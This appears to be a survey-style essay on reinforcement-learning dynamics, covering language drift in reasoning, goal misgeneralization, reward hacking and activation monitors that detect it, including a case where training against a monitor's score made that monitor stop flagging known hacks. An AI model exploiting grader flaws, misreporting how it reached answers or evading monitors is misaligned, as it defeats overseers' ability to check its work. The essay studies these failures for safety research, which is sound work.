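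A change in writing style is a change in the policy, and it needn't involve any particular change in the features. A small adjustment to the readout could change which words the model produces. Only comparing activations on the same fixed text can distinguish a change in representation from a change in writing style.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study changes that make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow. They define *language drift* as the average, over prompts, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

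Σ P(z, y) log [P(z, y) / π(z, y)],

where z is the written reasoning, y is the answer, P is the probability that human language gives to the pair, and π is the probability the model gives to it. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match, and it grows without limit as the model stops producing something that people do write.

Their first theorem is that training that rewards only correct answers places no upper limit on this drift. Suppose a model can write its reasoning in plain or garbled language, and both lead to the right answer equally often. Its reward is then the same whatever mixture it uses. If people write plainly 99% of the time, the drift from the reasoning alone is about 0.64 when the model writes plainly half the time, 4.5 when it does so 1% of the time, and 13.6 when it does so one time in a million. The theorem applies to any sequence of checkpoints whose reward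 never falls, including one whose reward stays constant.

In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce fixed examples of reasoning, so its loss would rise if it stopped giving those examples a reasonable probability. Sullivan and Koller prove that this keeps the drift below some finite value.

As Sullivan and Koller acknowledge, the first theorem describes what the reward permits, which may differ from what training produces. They also prove that any cap on language drift lowers the maximum reward a model can achieve, and they argue that developers may have to choose between readable reasoning and performance. That argument goes further than the proof supports, because their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that reasoned exactly as people do but made fewer mistakes would also count as drifting. The highest possible reward requires the probability of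 every lower-reward answer to approach zero, and that alone makes the divergence infinite. Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that if human-like reasoning leads to answers people wouldn't reach, its meaning must have changed.

Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on GSM8K with both reinforcement learning and supervised learning, using five random seeds for each. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they had other language models predict the answer from part of it, without the question. For Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, the predictions were worse when the reasoning came from reinforcement learning, even when the checkpoints compared had similar accuracy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, there was almost no difference.

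They attribute the exception to differences in how new the task was to each model. Before training, Qwen already gave a correct answer about 61% of the time, but it often went on to invent further questions, and the grader scored only the last answer. Much of its improvement, to 79%, came from learning to stop. Llama improved from about 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%, so these two models had to learn more new behaviour. Sullivan and Koller argue that reinforcement learning stays close to the original model when it can succeed by making existing behaviour more likely, and that language drifts when it can't. This is more a plausible hypothesis than an established rule, because they tested only three models, one of which was the exception.

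Llama and Gemma models trained from different seeds were also worse at following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after supervised learning, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. However, the experiments compare two training methods and don't follow one model over time. Supervised training may have made reasoning easier to read than it was at the start, which would make the drift under reinforcement learning look larger than it was. The checkpoints with similar accuracy are also not successive checkpoints on a plateau.

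A model's reasoning can also stop matching its answer while remaining readable. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) describes a model that reasons about an image, names an object and draws a box around it, but earns reward only for the position of the box. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning, the share of test cases with a correct box but the wrong object name rose from 4.01% to 4.98%, a small but statistically significant increase across 10,000 cases. Box accuracy rose by 1.4 points over the same period, so tracking the reward alone would not have revealed these additional mismatches.

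## Behaviour that reward does not reveal, and what internal monitors add

The vision-language model that named the wrong object lost no reward for it. An agent can also pursue the wrong goal without losing reward in training, as the mouse did when it learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when such an agent still acts competently in new surroundings, but towards a goal its designers didn't intend.

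### Two goals with the same return

Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in 2022. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, and always put the coin at the end of the level. When they then moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the end of the level. Both behaviours had earned the same return in training, so no amount of return data from training would have shown which one an agent had learned.

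A few training levels that separate the two goals can help, but they have little effect on average return because they are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent trained to get close to the maximum average return can misgeneralize. Training that gets close to the lowest possible worst-case regret rules this out, because worst-case regret counts these levels in full, however rare they are. In their grid-world experiments, methods that select high-regret levels prevented misgeneralization better than random sampling did, though not perfectly. How often these levels must appear therefore depends on how the training levels are chosen.

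These studies compare different policies, or one policy under different conditions. They show that the same return can be consistent with two different goals, but not that an agent's goal changes during a plateau in return.

### A distinction that fades while return holds

Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, comes closer to showing change over time. The work concerns agents with memory, which may need to act differently in identical-looking situations because of something they observed earlier. Such an agent's behaviour depends on internal information if, for some observation o, there are two internal states h and h′ with

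π(· | o, h) ≠ π(· | o, h′).

To measure this dependence, an experimenter gives the agent one of two cues, then shows it the same final observation o* either way. The distance between the two responses is

d = Σₐ |π(a | o*, h₀) − π(a | o*, h₁)|,

where h₀ and h₁ are the internal states that the two cues produce. If the agent goes left 90% of the time after one cue and 20% after the other, d is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The maximum is 2, and an agent that ignores the cue scores 0. The formula is twice the one Schaul and colleagues use for policy churn, but it compares two memories of one policy instead of two policies.

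An agent with a small d can't do well after both cues if they require different actions. Galozy proves that if a wrong action costs at least Δ, the agent's return under the least favourable mix of cues is at most

V_max − (Δ/2)(1 − d),

where V_max is the highest possible return. This limit has no force once d exceeds 1. However, the probability of any single action can differ by at most d/2 between the two cues, so the same argument also works with d/2 in place of d.

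The main theorem gives conditions under which further training shrinks d. Let J₀ be the return after the common cue, J₁ the return after the rare one, and δ the share of episodes with the rare cue. Training then increases (1 − δ)J₀ + δJ₁. Suppose the gradient of J₀ pushes the weights with a strength of at least k in the direction that reduces d fastest, and the gradient of J₁ has a length of at most L. Then d falls, for a small enough step, whenever

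δ < k / (k + L).

With k = 1 and L = 9, the condition holds if the rare cue appears in fewer than 10% of episodes. If it appears in 2%, the combined push toward a smaller d is at least 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.80. The theorem assumes rather than proves the most important part, that getting better after the common cue also shrinks d. An agent could instead improve without changing its response to the rare cue.

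Galozy tested whether the assumption holds in a small memory task. The agent sees a cue, spends several steps matching random distractors, and then sees a final observation that is always the same. It earns a reward of 1 for the action that fits the cue. Galozy first trained recurrent actor-critic agents with both cues equally common until d exceeded 1.90, then continued training with one cue in 98% of episodes. Return stayed close to optimal on this mix but got worse on the mix with the proportions reversed. The measured push toward a smaller d stayed positive while d was shrinking, as the theorem requires.

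After this second stage, d averaged 1.37 over ten runs, compared with 1.94 when the mix was 60 to 40. Agents with 128 hidden units ended with no higher d than agents with 32, so limited capacity doesn't explain the loss.

A simple calculation shows why this barely affected return. If the agent has two actions and still chooses correctly 99% of the time after the common cue, a d of 1.37 means it chooses correctly only about 69% of the time after the rare one. The rare cue appears in 2% of episodes, so the loss lowers the average final reward by about 0.006. If that cue appeared in 98% of episodes instead, the average final reward would be about 0.70.

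Return stayed flat while this single agent's policy changed. The environment also changed, though, because Galozy altered the mix of cues at the start of the second stage. The reward for a correct final action also dropped from 5 to 1, and training included weight decay and a bonus for random behaviour. Either of these last two could weaken a distinction that reward rarely reinforces, so the reward gradient may not be the only cause.

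The agents' hidden states after the two cues also became more alike. The distance between them was 27% smaller with the 98% mix than with the 60% mix, while d was 29% smaller. Galozy suggests that this convergence could serve as an early warning because it precedes visible failure on the rare cue, but does not say by how long. An experimenter who can present the rare cue can measure d directly from the agent's actions, so the hidden states seem to add little here.

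### Traits that reward selects without measuring

Rising reward can also be misleading. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes *reward hacking* as behaviour that scores highly without solving the task in the intended way. For example, a coding model might exploit a flaw in the program that tests its solutions. As it does so more often, its average reward rises, and the reward curve gives no sign of the problem.

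According to Hu and colleagues, research suggests that reward hacking could generalize to deception, sabotage of research and other dangerous behaviour. Part of the evidence comes from a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that learning to hack rewards can make a model more broadly misaligned. The hacks spread because they increased reward, so this change occurred while reward was rising rather than stable.

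Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't affect the grade. Suppose answers that exploit a flaw in a test always pass, while other answers pass 40% of the time. Some answers also contain a false claim about how the model reached its solution, which doesn't affect whether they pass. If 30% of the answers with a false claim exploit the flaw, their average reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. If only 5% of the answers without a false claim exploit it, their average reward is 0.43. Training will therefore tend to reinforce false claims, because they are more common in answers that exploit the flaw.

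The speed of such a change depends on how common the trait already is. Take the simplest policy, with a single adjustable score that sets the probability p of showing the trait. One small step of ordinary gradient ascent on expected reward changes p by about

η p²(1 − p)²(R₁ − R₀),

where η is the learning rate, R₁ is the average reward with the trait, and R₀ is the average without it. With the same difference in reward, a trait that appears half the time grows about 640 times faster than one that appears 1% of the time. A hack can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. If R₁ equals R₀, the average push is zero, as it is for a choice between equally short routes.

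This formula is too simple for a large network, where traits share weights and appear in many contexts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. The goal is to replace qualitative arguments about why misaligned traits spread with measurements, so that developers can correct the cause. The method starts from how often traits appear in a model's behaviour, which developers can track whether reward is rising or flat.

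### A monitor built before the model learned to cheat

One way to recognize a trait so that it can be measured is to monitor the model's activations. Many such monitors are trained on a model that already misbehaves. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), for instance, trains its monitor on activations from one model fine-tuned entirely on reward-hacking examples and another fine-tuned on none. A developer who hopes to catch a new behaviour early doesn't yet have a model that shows it.

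In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built their monitor on an earlier checkpoint instead. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, writes solutions to competitive-programming problems in an environment where flaws in the testing program let wrong solutions pass. Its instructions describe the flaws and tell it not to exploit them. Manual review confirmed hacks in 5 of 1,995 responses from the original model. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the model hacked in about half of its responses.

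To prepare the monitor, Ustaomeroglu and Qu had another language model write 1,035 examples of reasoning and answers. The writer exploits a flaw in about half of them, and in the rest it either considers a hack and rejects it or solves the problem honestly. They fed this text through the original model and recorded its activations at one layer. They then trained a small network to compress the activations up to each token into 128 numbers, called a *macrostate*. Training made each macrostate predict the next one and its first number indicate whether the text at that point belonged to a hack.

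They then froze the monitor and applied it to 553 responses from the later model. The monitor flags a response when at least 20 tokens score above 0.7. It flagged all 278 responses that contained a hack and 14 of the 275 that didn't, a false-alarm rate of 5.1%. A separate language model labelled the passages and found reasoning related to hacking in ten of those 14. For individual tokens, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.995.

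Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor outperformed a linear probe and a difference-of-means score trained on the same text. The size of this advantage for whole responses is uncertain, because they chose the monitor's threshold in an exploratory way and set the baselines' thresholds by a different rule. Some knowledge of the later model may also have leaked into the training text, since the people who designed the writer's instructions had already read some of that model's responses.

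A 5.1% false-alarm rate would be a bigger problem when hacks are rare. If hacks made up 0.25% of responses, as in the original model, 10,000 responses would contain about 25 hacks and the monitor would raise about 508 false alarms. There could be fewer false alarms in practice, because a model that seldom hacks probably reasons less often about hacks that it then rejects. But early in training, when a warning would be most useful, most alarms could still be false.

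The test also can't show that the monitor detects more hacks than a check of the output. Ustaomeroglu and Qu labelled responses as hacked by searching the final answers for known patterns in the code. The same search would therefore have flagged every hack and raised no false alarms.

Unlike the search, the monitor shows where in the reasoning the hack begins. One of the supposed false alarms was a response in which the model committed to a hack but stopped before giving an answer, so there was no code to search. A version of the macrostates trained without hacking labels also moved, on average, toward states associated with hacking before the first token labelled as a hack. But the text before that token sometimes already discussed hacks, so a reader might have noticed the change at the same time.

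The intervention results suggest that the monitor detects something the model uses. Ustaomeroglu and Qu adjusted the later model's activations to lower the hacking score whenever it rose above 0.5. On 64 problems, the share of responses with a detected hack fell from 37.5% to zero. The model still solved all twelve problems it had previously solved without hacking, plus two more, but it also left more problems unanswered.

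### When the representation moves away from the monitor

A frozen monitor works only if training doesn't move the information it reads. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this by training versions of their monitor on activations from either the original or the later model. On the later model's responses, both kinds detected every hack, with similar numbers of false alarms. The features that indicate hacking therefore survived this round of reinforcement learning well enough for a monitor trained on the original model to recognize them. The comparison covers one small update and one random seed.

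The result was different when the monitor's score was part of the training loss. By step 720, the original monitor no longer flagged known hacking responses when they were run through the newly trained models. The text was the same, so the models' representation of it must have changed. When flagged responses received a lower reward instead, the monitor still recognized nearly all the known hacking responses, and hacking stayed close to zero in all three training runs.

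In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen monitors more widely. Duan trained linear probes on two language models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and unsafe prompts among harmless ones that resemble them, then tested the probes on updated versions of the same models. Duan counted a fall in AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.05 or more as a large drop.

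Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, caused large drops in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning caused them in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. In about 14% of the fine-tuning cases, the AUC fell below 0.70, which Duan regards as too low for the probe to be usable. Probes for private information had large drops most often, in 57% of all their cases, compared with 8% for the probes that separated unsafe prompts from harmless ones.

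The updated activations usually still encoded the information, but in a different direction. New probes trained on them recovered most of the lost performance. In a set of targeted tests, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 cases that needed it, without any new labels.

The contrast between the two studies may come from the kind of training. Duan used fine-tuning on chosen text, whereas Runwal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to change a model's weights much less. But the studies also differ in their models, tasks and monitors. Duan's 2,520 cases include many probes on different layers of the same two models, so they are far from independent. Rechecking a monitor after every round of training would be safer than assuming that reinforcement learning changes the model too little to affect the monitor.

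### A monitor for a failing robot

In robot control, a useful monitor has to warn before the robot drops something. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for such a signal in OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. They kept the model's weights fixed and altered its images. The model succeeded in 57 of 100 simulated episodes with normal images, but only 17 times when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

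They recorded one activation vector per step and trained a logistic probe to recognize the steps shortly before a failure. Among steps from failed episodes in which a black rectangle covered part of the image, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.972. As a baseline, they measured how much the robot's actions varied when they shifted the image slightly. This measure had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance. The probe's AUROC dropped to 0.689 when they displaced the image instead of covering part of it.

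The high score is weak evidence that the probe can predict new failures, because the episodes used to fit and test it shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Failures also tend to come late in an episode, and the time limit marks the failure if nothing else does. A probe that tracked how far an episode had progressed might therefore score well without detecting any fault. The number of elapsed steps would be a useful baseline because it is easy to record.

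The warnings were also too frequent. With normal images, the best probe began a warning 3.32 times per episode on average. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since 43% of the episodes ended in failure if the robot failed as often as before. But even if one warning in each failed episode was correct, nearly 2.9 per episode would still be false or repeated. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from these same episodes, so the 3.32 average is more a check on the threshold than a measured false-alarm rate. Their main results show how well the probe ranks steps but don't include lead times.

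The model's weights never changed, so none of this is evidence of drift. The loss of 40 successes per 100 episodes was also clear from the results. The probe might still help by flagging a mistake early enough to stop the robot during an episode, since the success rate is only known after episodes end.

### Cheaper checks

A small GRPO experiment shows that a probe can add little when the output already reveals a hack. Qwen2.5-0.5B learned arithmetic from a grader that also accepted one particular wrong answer. At first the model never found this flaw, so training could not reinforce exploiting it. The experiment then used harder problems and added the wrong answer to the prompt as a hint, with an example of copying it. After about five training steps, the model copied the hint every time. Its true accuracy fell from 64% to zero, while the reward rose because the grader accepted every copied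 answer.

A linear probe on the model's activations separated hacked from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. But comparing the answer with the hint classified every answer correctly, and answer size alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 because the wrong answers tended to be larger. Before the model began to write, when a warning could have prevented the hack, the probe's AUROC was 0.565, barely above chance. The experiment used one small model and one seed per run, and the hack was crude enough for an output check to catch easily.

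Making the flaw harder to exploit also worked better than monitoring it. When the grader required several lines of working, without checking whether they were correct, the hack almost never appeared and true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The model already tended to write honest reasoning, but not false working that led to the hint.

Another language model can read the responses to look for less obvious hacks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind that reads three examples, including the reasoning, from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps and estimates when hacking began. Such a small sample can easily miss a hack that is just starting to spread. If 5% of responses at a step contain the hack, all three examples will be clean 86% of the time. Reading 60 responses would reduce this to about 5%.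 Activation monitors and simple text searches take little compute, so they can be run on every response, though a text search only works if someone knows what to search for.

Testing a rare case also takes little effort when the experimenter can create it. In Galozy's memory task, 50 episodes with the rare cue would be enough to reveal a fall in accuracy from 99% to about 69%, since the expected number of mistakes would rise from less than one to about 15. If the experimenter waited for the cue to occur naturally, it would take about 2,500 episodes to get those 50. In CoinRun, experimenters can find out the agent's goal by moving the coin, without looking inside the network. A set of held-out environments can reveal many possible changes at once, and developers can run it on every checkpoint, even if reward has stopped changing.

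All these checks require someone to anticipate the problem, but so do most internal monitors. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor was trained on written examples of three known flaws, and each of Duan's probes tests for one chosen property. An internal monitor is most likely to be worth the effort when the output doesn't provide enough information, such as when two models give the same answer for different reasons, or when someone must intervene before the output is complete.

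To measure how much a monitor adds in such cases, researchers need labels that don't come from the output check it is compared with. For coding models, they could also run every solution through a grader without the flaws and mark each one that passes only the flawed grader. They could then compare the activation monitor, the text search and the language-model reader on the same responses, at the same false-alarm rate, starting from the first checkpoint where a hack appears.
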